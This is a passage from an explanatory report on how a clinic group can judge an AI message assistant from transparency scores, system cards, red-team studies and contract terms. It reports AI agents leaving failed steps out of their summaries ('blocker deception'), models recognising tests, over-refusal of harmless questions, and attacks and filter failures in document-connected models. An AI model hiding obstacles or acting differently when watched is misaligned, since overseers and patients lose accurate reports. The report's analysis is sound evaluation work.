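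The perfect score for change logs shows only that each company published a log. Six of the companies disclosed no versioning protocol (rules for numbering and retiring versions), so a vendor might struggle to tell which version it was using. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined more broadly how nine providers disclose changes after launch. The providers averaged 44.4% of the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest at 62.2%.

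### How far to trust the fall from 58 to 40

Much of the 17-point drop in the average score, from 58 in the 2024 edition to 41, comes from changes in what the researchers measured and which companies they scored. They wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and kept nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that they deliberately made several indicators stricter. Previously, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation".

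The list of companies also changed, with four new ones averaging 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the headline drop. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM and Writer improved greatly. All nine prepared their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, and reports that researchers compile tend to score about half as much. That may partly explain why Mistral's score fell by 37 points. Mistral also switched its entry from a model with publicly downloadable weights to a closed one.

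Some of the decline is nevertheless real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies no longer disclosed information they had given in 2024, even on indicators that stayed the same. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. The two averages don't show how much less such developers now disclose.

Documentation can also score much higher on a different set of questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, rated the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act and found an average score of 64%. Models from Google, Meta and OpenAI were near the top, with 74%. The two assessments covered different models and asked for different facts, so their results don't contradict each other. A clinic group should be wary of a vendor that quotes a transparency score without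 the questions behind it.

In October 2026, Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 models or groups of models with public weights in *What Carries Forward?*, looking only at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Only two of the 41 entries had adequate information on the mix of languages in the data, and only three on the mix of subjects. The sample favours well-documented models because the researchers generally required a technical report.

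They also compared successive releases in the same family. In 24 comparisons, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Even when the score rose, a release could omit information that a particular deployer needed. Meta's score rose from 6 to 8 out of 24 between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but its disclosures no longer met the requirement on languages. If the clinics' vendor had made that upgrade, the documentation would have improved overall but become less useful for judging replies in Portuguese. Islam and Zaman caution that such a loss doesn't prove that Meta hid anything, since a developer may not have repeated an old description that still held. They recommend that every release state which earlier descriptions still apply. Until developers do that, the clinics should note beside each answer which version it describes.

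### Withheld, unmeasured and unknowable facts

A missing fact leaves the same blank in a card whatever the reason for it, but the reason determines who could fill it.

Some facts are *withheld*, meaning the developer has them but chooses not to publish them. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33, and Google on 30. A missing language breakdown for the training data would usually count as withheld, since a developer can measure it. A reply can also appear to address a question without answering it. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that when the researchers asked for the main sources of user data in Google's training set, the reply began with a general description of a large-scale dataset and scored zero.

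Developers have reasons for withholding information. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It also warned that details about training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful material for a model to learn from. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to stay silent. These arguments have some merit for a list of data sources, but much less for the percentage of text in Portuguese, which would be of little help to a rival or an attacker.

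Other facts are *unmeasured*, though a developer could find them out. Suppose Google tested Gemini on questions about drug doses, some of which had also appeared in its training data. A high score could reflect memory more than skill. Google has both the training data and the test, so it could measure the overlap. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed enough about this overlap to earn the point, and none of Islam and Zaman's 41 entries met the requirement. Some developers had, however, reported the overlap for selected tests. Google could also measure the model's error rate on a standard set of dose questions, and the vendor could do the same for the whole assistant.

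An outsider often can't tell whether a developer withheld information or never collected it. Google may have run a dosing test and kept the result private, or it may never have thought to run one. The clinics can ask, so that they know whether to request the existing result or a new test.

The remaining facts are *unknowable* to the developer from its own position. IBM and Writer told the index's researchers that they lacked key information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what purposes. The researchers generally awarded the point if a company said that it lacked a fact and named the party that had it, so even a score of 95 can include points for facts that the company doesn't have. At the clinics, this category includes the share of wrong doses that nurses catch and the age of the medication lists.

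### What full dataset documentation could and could not tell the clinics

If the developer published everything about its training data, including every source, language and filter, the clinics would learn a good deal. For example, if the data ended in January and the recommended dose of a drug changed in March, the model could not have learned the new dose from that data. The clinics would know to test that drug first and to check whether the assistant looks up current guidance.

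The mix of languages in the training data can give a similar warning. Suppose that 1% of the training text is in Portuguese and nearly all of that comes from Brazil, while most of the clinics' Portuguese-speaking patients grew up in the Azores, where people speak the language differently. This suggests that the assistant may misunderstand some of these patients, but it doesn't show how often.

Results from other languages show how much documentation can leave out. Stanford HAI describes a test of everyday reasoning in Slovenian. With questions in a regional dialect instead of the standard language, the accuracy of some of the best models fell by nearly half. A dataset record with one percentage for "Slovenian" would not have distinguished the two, and even a separate line for the dialect would not have revealed the size of the loss. In a set of Arabic tests, a model from the region outscored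 GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a well-known developer's name is also a poor guide to performance.

The size of the problem is hard to predict because the result depends on more than the amount of text. A model can apply some of what it learns in English to Portuguese. A large collection of Portuguese text may be of poor quality or include text in another language that was mislabeled as Portuguese. Later training can fix a weakness or add one. The vendor's instructions also change the output, and patients in pain write differently from the website text that makes up much of what developers collect.

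If questions about doses are as common in the clinics' Portuguese messages as in their other messages, the clinics receive 40 of them in Portuguese each month. An error rate of 3% would produce about one wrong draft a month, and 15% would produce six. Either error rate is possible when the dataset record shows 1% Portuguese.

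## Reading red-team reports and system cards for what they leave out

The clinics can't tell from data documentation whether to expect one or six Portuguese drafts with a wrong dose each month. System cards and red-team reports are more useful because they include measured failure rates. But each rate was measured under the conditions of one test, and the same model can fail at a very different rate under other conditions.

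### Six questions about a reported test

Suppose the vendor states in its brochure that the model behind the assistant gave unsafe answers in 2% of safety tests. Before the clinics use that figure, they need to know who ran the tests, which version of the model the testers used, what instructions and tools it had, which prompts they used, how many attempts they made, and how they judged the answers.

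It can be hard to tell which version of a system card a vendor is referring to. In 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a card for an update to two related models, on 7 October; and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. A vendor that mentions "the GPT-6 tests" could mean any of the three. The cards also change after publication. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A vendor's copy saved before then would not include that warning.

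*Instructions and tools* matter because testers may run a model alone, or inside the developer's own chat service with its filters switched on. The clinics' assistant runs with the vendor's instructions, a link to patient records and a search through clinic leaflets, so neither test setup matches it.

It also matters *who ran the test*. A developer has the best access to its model and the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders have less at stake but may get less time or access. The GPT-6 Astra card includes outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Those tests concern alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so they add little information about drug doses.

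Test prompts are often harder than ordinary requests. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on challenging requests from real use and from red-teamers. This is a sensible way to test whether a new model has improved, but the failure rate on difficult requests will usually be higher than the rate on ordinary ones. A set of easy questions would instead give a failure rate lower than the ordinary one.

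The number of attempts can change a red-team result even if the rest of the test stays the same. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 10% chance of success. A tester who tries it five times has a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming the attempts are independent. A report could accurately give either figure as the success rate.

Finally, a *judge*, either a person or another model, decides what counts as unsafe. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, accepts specialised advice as long as the answer includes a disclaimer. That may suit a general chatbot, but a clinic can't reasonably tell a patient what dose to take and then say that the reply is not medical advice.

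A model can also look safe because it is unhelpful, as would an assistant that told every patient to phone the clinic. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave models harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, refused to answer 22% of them. It had produced few unsafe answers in the main safety test, partly because it often wrongly treated the documents as irrelevant.

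### Attacks and everyday use

Gehrmann and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg collected 10,400 messages from four red-team events on systems that answer questions about finance. Annotators judged 5,898 of the messages unsafe, along with 772 of the 7,340 answers (about 11%). This doesn't mean that 11% of answers to Bloomberg's customers are unsafe, because most customers are not trying to make the system misbehave.

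Suppose a red team can get the clinics' assistant to reveal another patient's details in 20% of attempts. If two people a month each try this once, the clinics should expect about five disclosures a year. The assistant gets only 3% of dose questions wrong, but by the earlier estimate, at least 6 patients a month receive a wrong answer. On these figures, the everyday failure causes far more harm despite its lower rate.

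The order can easily reverse. If each message has an independent 20% chance of success, someone who sends 50 such messages is almost certain to succeed at least once. If the assistant can open every patient's record, one success could expose thousands of people. The clinics therefore need to know who would want to attack the system, how often they could try, and what the assistant can reach, and a red-team report can't help with any of these.

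Protection against attacks can also cause everyday harm. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests when only one request in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the filter catches every attack, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one. At the clinics, it would block four malicious messages a month and about 400 harmless ones. If 1% of those 400 were urgent, it would block four urgent messages a month.

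### When the deployed system differs from the tested one

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. This seems safe, since the model can work from approved text. An and colleagues tested that assumption with 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions that a model should refuse.

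The researchers first asked each question alone, then supplied the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia and told the model to answer only from those. Letting the model also use its own knowledge, in a third version, made almost no difference. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with documents, with large increases in unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

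Harmful documents explain only part of the change. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the paragraphs were safe. In one case, a model used a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also drew on their own knowledge after being told not to. An and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over poorly to summarising sources because it mostly uses questions without documents, but they did not establish the cause.

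The six questions help show how far the 9.2% applies to the clinics.

| Question | The test behind the 9.2% | The clinics' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 2024 | Whichever model the vendor runs this month |
| Which instructions and tools? | Five Wikipedia paragraphs, with an instruction to use only those | Clinic leaflets, patient records and the vendor's instructions |
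| Who ran it? | Researchers at Bloomberg and two universities | Nobody has tested this combination yet |
| On what prompts? | 5,592 harmful questions | 40,000 messages a month, nearly all well meant |
| How many attempts? | One answer per question in each condition | Patients can write again as often as they like |
| Judged how? | By Llama Guard 2, a model that labels text safe or unsafe | A nurse or doctor would have to judge |

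A developer's test without documents is a poor guide to how often a model will fail once the vendor connects it to a document search. Even in 2025, the effect of adding documents varied widely. With safe documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure rate rose from 0.3% to only 0.7%, while GPT-4o's rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Newer models may cope better. The ranking of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same, so the developer's test still has some value when choosing between models. Researchers have since built tests specifically for models connected to a document search, including *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026).

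Giving a model documents can also make some attacks less effective. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it would normally refuse. Most of the attacks that worked on the model alone failed when it had documents. Attacks developed with documents worked better, but adding the attack text changed which documents the search returned, which made the attacks less effective. A red-team report on the model alone could therefore overstate the danger of a particular attack to the clinics' assistant and miss other attacks that would work.

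Filters present a similar problem. A vendor may add a separate model that checks messages and answers for unsafe content, and quote its test results. Gehrmann and colleagues drew up a list of risks for financial firms, including disclosing confidential information, giving investment advice and helping with market abuse, then ran four such filters on their red-team data. As supplied, the best filter caught 22% of the unsafe messages and 12% of the unsafe answers. Most of the filters missed a question about whether to buy a particular fund that day. None caught a request for documents showing how to keep a company's failure to meet environmental and social standards out of a quarterly report.

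The researchers then added the financial risks to the filters' instructions. One filter, ShieldGemma, caught 35% of unsafe messages, up from 10%, but it also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions written by experts. At that rate, it would flag about 13,000 harmless messages a month at the clinics.

General filters predictably miss violations of rules on investment advice, because their developers had not trained them for it. Their performance on topics they were meant to cover, such as violence and weapons, is more worrying. Llama Guard 3's developer reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on its own test, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On comparable topics in Bloomberg's data, the filter scored 0.34. The definitions differed somewhat, but the researchers thought this explained only a small part of the drop.

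The clinics have their own equivalents of improper investment advice. A polite reply telling a patient to stop a blood thinner before a dental appointment could cause a stroke if the patient follows it. A general filter would have little reason to block the reply, because it contains no violence, hatred or sexual content.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI results that show this in GPT-6.2 Astra. This recognition makes test results a less reliable guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use.

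### Agents that leave out what went wrong

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Their system card has a section on this problem, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception".

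Suppose the clinics let their assistant book appointments. A patient asks to see a doctor about a lump, and the assistant tries to book a visit, but the booking software doesn't respond. If the assistant reports the failure, a receptionist can make the booking by hand. But if it only drafts a friendly reply about what to bring, the receptionist has no reason to check, and the patient may wait two weeks for an appointment that nobody made.

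Anyone deploying an agent needs to know about this tendency because staff often see only the agent's account of its work, and they can't tell from a tidy summary that a step failed. The clinics can respond before they have their own figures, for example by having the booking software alert staff directly when a booking fails.

They still need to find out whether their assistant runs on GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, but those instructions don't come with the model, so a vendor building a different product would have to write its own and check that they work.

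The clinics also need to know how often their software fails to make a booking and how often the assistant doesn't mention the failure, which OpenAI could not measure for them. If the assistant attempts 400 bookings a month and 2% fail, there are 8 failures. If it doesn't mention a quarter of those, 2 patients a month have no appointment and nobody knows. The phrase "more often" in OpenAI's test results is a reason for the clinics to look for the problem, but they have to measure both rates in their own system.

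Few companies publish even this much about their agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about outside testing. Many companies rely on the underlying model's card. Staufer and colleagues object that an agent's planning, tools and memory also affect how safely it behaves, and tests of the model alone may not cover them.

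The gaps were widest in products that businesses buy to automate their work, which lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat products. A blank entry means the researchers found nothing public, so some companies may have run tests and kept the results private or shared them with customers. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index excludes agents made for a single field, so it has no entry for a medical message assistant.

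Businesses that use HubSpot Breeze, one of their case studies, are in a position similar to the clinics'. They build agents from templates. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested the product's security, but published neither the methods nor the results. The agents' actions require approval by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act without it. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and that its customers cannot inspect the underlying model. A buyer who switches off approval therefore creates a system that neither company has tested in that form.

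### Which harms developers report least

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines what developers report about seven kinds of social impact. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It also uses interviews with ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

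The researchers scored each source on each kind of impact, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates how much more careful the third-party evaluators were. The researchers found many of the third-party evaluations by searching for each kind of impact, so those evaluations had something to report about it, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every kind it left out. Because the scores measure detail, a badly designed test could also get a 3 if it was described thoroughly.

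The averages for four large developers show where the clinics are most likely to find something.

| Kind of impact | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Privacy | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Environmental costs | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
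| Financial costs | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Two of the clinics' harms fall in thinly covered rows. The unequal performance row applies to patients who write in Portuguese, and the privacy row applies to replies that reveal private facts. Even a score of 3 for privacy would only partly help, because that category mainly concerns whether a model leaks personal information from its training data, rather than whether a relative could read a patient's reply in a shared account.

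Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content. Only 8% of their reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders wrote little about this either, since they depend on developers for the facts. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias also declined. Meta, for instance, gave detailed results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions of bias for its most recent release in the study. However, the average across all seven topics rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025. The data end there, so the study can't show how well the system cards of late 2026 cover these topics.

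Some of the interviewees' explanations described real difficulties. One interviewee called bias "very contextual" and thought no adequate tests existed, while others mentioned a shortage of researchers and the time needed to design new methods. Sensitive content is easier to define and measure, which may partly explain why developers report on it more. Energy use is hard to convert into environmental impact if the data centre's operator won't reveal its location.

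Other reasons were more about the company's interests. One interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or meet a legal requirement, and described bias as something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another thought companies avoided reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is. But the fall in environmental reporting is hard to attribute to a lack of methods, because developers had reported these costs before.

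As with the blanks in model cards, what the clinics can hope to obtain depends on why the information was left out. A large customer may be able to persuade a developer to share an embarrassing result, but the developer can't share a result if it has no good test to produce one.

### Are developers right to leave things out?

Developers have better reasons for selective reporting than avoiding embarrassment. Their main arguments are that full reports could expose trade secrets, could help people misuse a model, and would be too long to read, and that nobody can foresee every use.

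The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the exact wording of an attack that still works, or a test in which a model gave useful instructions for making a weapon. Publishing either could do harm, and the clinics need neither. But the clinics would gain a good deal from learning that testers made 500 attempts to extract personal data, that 12 succeeded, and that a doctor judged the results, while an attacker would gain little. The risk of misuse is also not a reason to withhold reports of ordinary failures. A nurse who reads that a model often overlooks patients' allergies knows what to check, and the same information is of very little use to an attacker.

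Length is also a problem. Anthropic's September 2026 card already runs to about 210 pages, and few clinic managers will read it all. Yet a long card can still leave out the conditions of a test, even though the six answers about a test would fit in a short table. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add that developers have no standard structure for system cards, which makes products hard to compare, and they recommend moving towards formats that software can read. A vendor could then extract the results on health or Portuguese without reading the chapters on weapons. Length is a good reason to write a short summary for deployers and put the details in an appendix, but not to withhold the details.

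The argument from unforeseeable uses holds for much of the clinics' table of harms, since OpenAI cannot know how long the clinics' messages wait or how many families share an account. But health advice is a foreseeable use, and the GPT-6 Astra card includes results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Developers can also foresee broad conditions without knowing each customer, such as that many vendors will connect a model to documents and that some of their tools will fail. A developer could test its model with and without documents, or with working and broken tools, and publish both results. OpenAI already runs a test with a broken search tool.

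Unforeseeable uses also don't explain the emptiest rows in Reuel and colleagues' table. A developer can report how much electricity it used to train a model, or what it paid the people who labelled the data, without knowing anything about the clinics. Unforeseeable uses do partly explain missing information about unequal performance across groups. A developer can compare a model's answers to the same medical questions in English and Portuguese, but it can't predict how a worried patient from the Azores will describe chest pain.

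## Asking suppliers for the missing information

A developer may have compared its model's answers in English and Portuguese without publishing the results, and a customer who asks might get them. The clinics can turn the blanks in their table of harms into questions for the vendor, leaving out those that only the clinics can fill, such as the age of their medication lists.

### Questions that call for evidence

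The clinics could ask a supplier, "In your latest test of the version you sell now, how many dose questions from adult patients did the assistant answer, and how many of its drafts gave a wrong dose?" Here the clinics specify the version, the population and the type of error, and request the number of cases as well as the number of errors. They can use the answer directly in their estimate of expected harms. "Is it safe for patients?" is a weaker question because a salesperson can answer "yes" without looking anything up, and the clinics can't check the answer.

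The number of cases matters because small tests miss errors. If the assistant gets 3% of dose questions wrong, more than half of 20-question tests will find no errors. Finding no errors is a good result on 2,000 questions but means very little on 20.

The ten questions below cover most of the clinics' harms. The sample answers are invented.

| Question | Who holds the answer | Good answer | Evasive answer |
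|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of which model does the assistant run on today? | Vendor | The exact version and the date of the last switch | "A leading language model" |
| In your latest test, how many drafts gave a wrong dose, and out of how many? | Vendor | 14 of 600, judged by nurses, with the errors listed | "The model passes medical exams" |
| How many urgent messages did the flag miss at the cut-off we will use, by age and language? | Vendor | Missed and total urgent messages for each group | "97% accurate" |
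| How often did a draft leave out advice to come in that a clinician thought necessary? | Vendor | A count from clinicians who read each message before its draft | "Staff review every reply" |
| How does the model do on health questions in European Portuguese? | Developer | Results beside those for English, or "we haven't tested it" | "Supports over 100 languages" |
| How did the rate of unsafe answers change when you connected the model to documents? | Developer | Both rates, for the same questions | A link to the model card |
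| Which parts of a patient's record can the assistant read and quote? | Vendor | A list of fields, and a way to switch each one off | "We comply with all privacy laws" |
| What do staff see when a booking fails? | Vendor | Results of a test with the booking software switched off | "Robust error handling" |
| What incidents have other clinics reported in the past year? | Vendor | Numbers, types and fixes, without the clinics' names | "No known issues" |
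| What changed in the past year, and how much warning did customers get? | Developer for the model, vendor for the rest | A dated list, with test results before and after | "We continuously improve our product" |

Every evasive answer in the table could be true. Only one message in 100 is urgent, so an assistant that flagged nothing would be right about 99% of messages while missing every urgent one. The clinics therefore can't tell from a figure of 97% how many urgent messages the assistant misses.

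"We haven't tested it" is a useful answer because it shows the clinics where to focus their own testing. Refusals are worth recording too. *Validating Vendor Models*, advice to banks from the consultancy RiskSpan, recommends asking vendors for unpublished test results and documenting the response in the bank's own report on the model.

The clinics can take some of their questions from a template for documenting health products, published by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US partnership of hospitals, companies and other organisations. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* describes a product in one health use, so it is closer to the clinics' needs than a developer's card for a general-purpose model. An early version, CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template*, has fields for the goal of each measurement, the result and its interpretation, the type of test, a description of the test data and a justification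 of the validation process. A vendor that filled in those fields for missed urgent messages would answer most of the third question in the table.

The card is still a draft, but CHAI's registry of completed cards already includes one for Aidoc's software, which flags bleeding inside the skull. CHAI announced in January 2026 that a guide from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, also uses the card. CHAI's members help shape the card. *Who we are* lists 218 health systems among them but puts industry's share of membership at 75%, so sellers have at least as much reason as buyers to want a card that sellers can comfortably complete.

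A 2024 US rule on health-record software provides another ready-made list. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a summary for academic medical centres, describes 31 facts about predictive tools that vendors should provide under the rule. They include the dates of the training data, the populations in the validation tests, known failure modes and the update history. The clinics can use the list in a contract whether or not the rule covers their assistant.

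### Contract terms and what they cost the supplier

A supplier's answer during a sale describes the product as it is that day. To keep getting information afterwards, the clinics need contract terms that require it, and each term puts a burden on the supplier. The clinics can adapt wording from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which public bodies can attach to a larger contract.

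*Test access before purchase* lets the clinics check the vendor's answers. They could ask for a four-week trial on old messages with the names removed, or send those messages to the vendor and get the drafts back. A trial gives the clinics more control, but the vendor has to open an account for people who may not buy. Both options take up the vendor's staff time and could lose it the sale. The Commission's clauses require a supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, against thresholds the parties set beforehand. But that test happens after the buyer has signed, so the clinics would have to agree on a trial separately.

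For *change notices*, it is hard to decide which changes count. The Commission's clauses require new documentation for every "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that breaks the agreed requirements or alters the system's purpose. An update that made replies in Portuguese slightly worse might not qualify. But if the clinics asked for notice of every change to the software, they would soon stop reading the notices. They could instead ask for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the standing instructions, the filters or the cut-off for urgency. The vendor would then have to hold back finished improvements for a month, so it would reasonably want an exception for urgent safety fixes.

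*The right to stay on an old version* gives the clinics time to test the new one. It is probably the most expensive term for the vendor, which has to run, secure and support two versions. The vendor may also be unable to promise it, since the developer can retire the old model. The Commission's clauses don't include this right, and their definition of the system covers "any new versions thereof". A 60-day overlap would be a more realistic request than an open-ended right. The clinics also need a plan for sorting messages by hand in case the assistant becomes unavailable.

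*Incident sharing* is valuable because a vendor can see patterns that no single customer can. Suppose the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names about once a year at each of 50 clinic groups. Each group sees one odd mistake a year, while the vendor could see about one a week. To share these reports, the vendor would have to investigate them, protect the other clinics' confidentiality and accept that the reports might be used in court. Clinics can make this easier by accepting reports without names, but they should ask for near misses as well as injuries. The Commission's clauses require suppliers to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but they don't expressly entitle a buyer to hear about incidents at other customers.

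After an incident, staff need *records for investigation*: the patient's message, the draft, the reply as sent, any documents the assistant retrieved, and the version that was running. At 40,000 messages a month, a year's records would cover 480,000 messages full of private medical details. Somebody has to store these securely, and a vendor may prefer not to hold data that thieves would want. The clinics could keep the text and ask the vendor to keep only the technical log. Under the Commission's clauses, the supplier keeps the logs under its control for the length of the contract and hands them over at the end, but real-time access is optional.

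*Permission to publish test results* mostly benefits other buyers. A vendor's standard terms may forbid publication, and the vendor has some reason to worry, because a bad result can circulate for years after the problem is fixed. The clinics could offer to give the vendor 30 days to correct factual errors and to put the version number on every result, but they shouldn't accept a veto. The Commission's clauses give the buyer the right to audit the supplier once a year or at any substantial modification, and to publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the agreement.

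### What public buyers and banks ask for

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a light version for others. The clauses are a working document, not an official position. The OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), updated in May 2026, still described the light version as a working document from February 2025. Private buyers can use the clauses too. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, they were already becoming a source of good practice for private contracts soon after their publication.

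The main weakness of the EU model clauses is that they leave the most important numbers blank. The annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy and security "an empty shell" and argues that the clauses will remain one until somebody writes a library of well-developed options for the annexes. The clinics would have to decide for themselves whether the flag may miss at most one urgent message in 20 or one in 100, and who would judge which messages were urgent.

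In 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on buying AI, one in April and one in December. The April memorandum is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). According to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, it tells agencies to include contract terms on testing before the award, performance checks, protection against dependence on one vendor, and the government's rights to its own data.

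The second memorandum, M-26-04, is more specific about documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies buying a large language model to request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards;
- guides for users;
- a way to report bad outputs.

An agency that needs more can ask about the system's standing instructions and filters, the developer's red-teaming, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes a vendor other than the developer has made. OMB adds that in some cases agencies will need test scores that compare several languages.

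These requests serve a narrow purpose. M-26-04 implements a presidential order against what the order calls "woke AI", and agencies use the answers to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. The same documents could help a buyer worried about drug doses, and OMB lets agencies use them more broadly when comparing offers if the invitation to bid lists this among its criteria. But an agency could meet the minimum requirements without asking for any error rates on its own task. The memorandum will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In May 2026, the US Department of Energy (DOE) made it mandatory purchasing policy for the whole department.

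US banks have bought models from outside for much longer, and their supervisors used to tell them directly what to ask for. In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve told banks to "require the vendor to provide developmental evidence" on a product's design and intended use. The agencies also expected vendors to supply test results, state their product's limitations, monitor its performance and disclose the findings to clients. Banks still had to check the product's performance using their own outcomes.

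The supervisors replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) still recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and monitor its results. But it no longer tells banks to require evidence from the vendor. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

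SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can still use the guidance when buying a conventional model to score loans, but can't cite it to a reluctant vendor when buying an assistant like the clinics'. The bank can't cite the 2011 text either, because OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded it. The Federal Reserve leaves such tools to each bank's own risk management. The supervisors announced in April that they would ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA (2026), a consultancy, still described that request as planned.

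### What a small buyer can obtain

Even the US government has had to soften its demands on AI suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause for AI. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the clause would have set rules on performance and managing changes, and overridden the sellers' own terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that by June GSA had published a version with an exception for trade secrets in the documentation duties. GSA had also dropped a broad licence to use a contractor's system for any lawful government purpose, and promised written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026)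 described it on 20 July in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

A clinic group has far less to offer a supplier than a national government does. Sanchez-Graells expects public buyers with limited skills to copy an industry standard into the blank annexes or let the bidders propose the terms, which would make the buyer a "rule-taker". He adds that the few buyers able to write strict terms probably don't need model clauses. He offers this as an intuition, and neither the Commission's clauses nor M-26-04 includes figures on what buyers have obtained.

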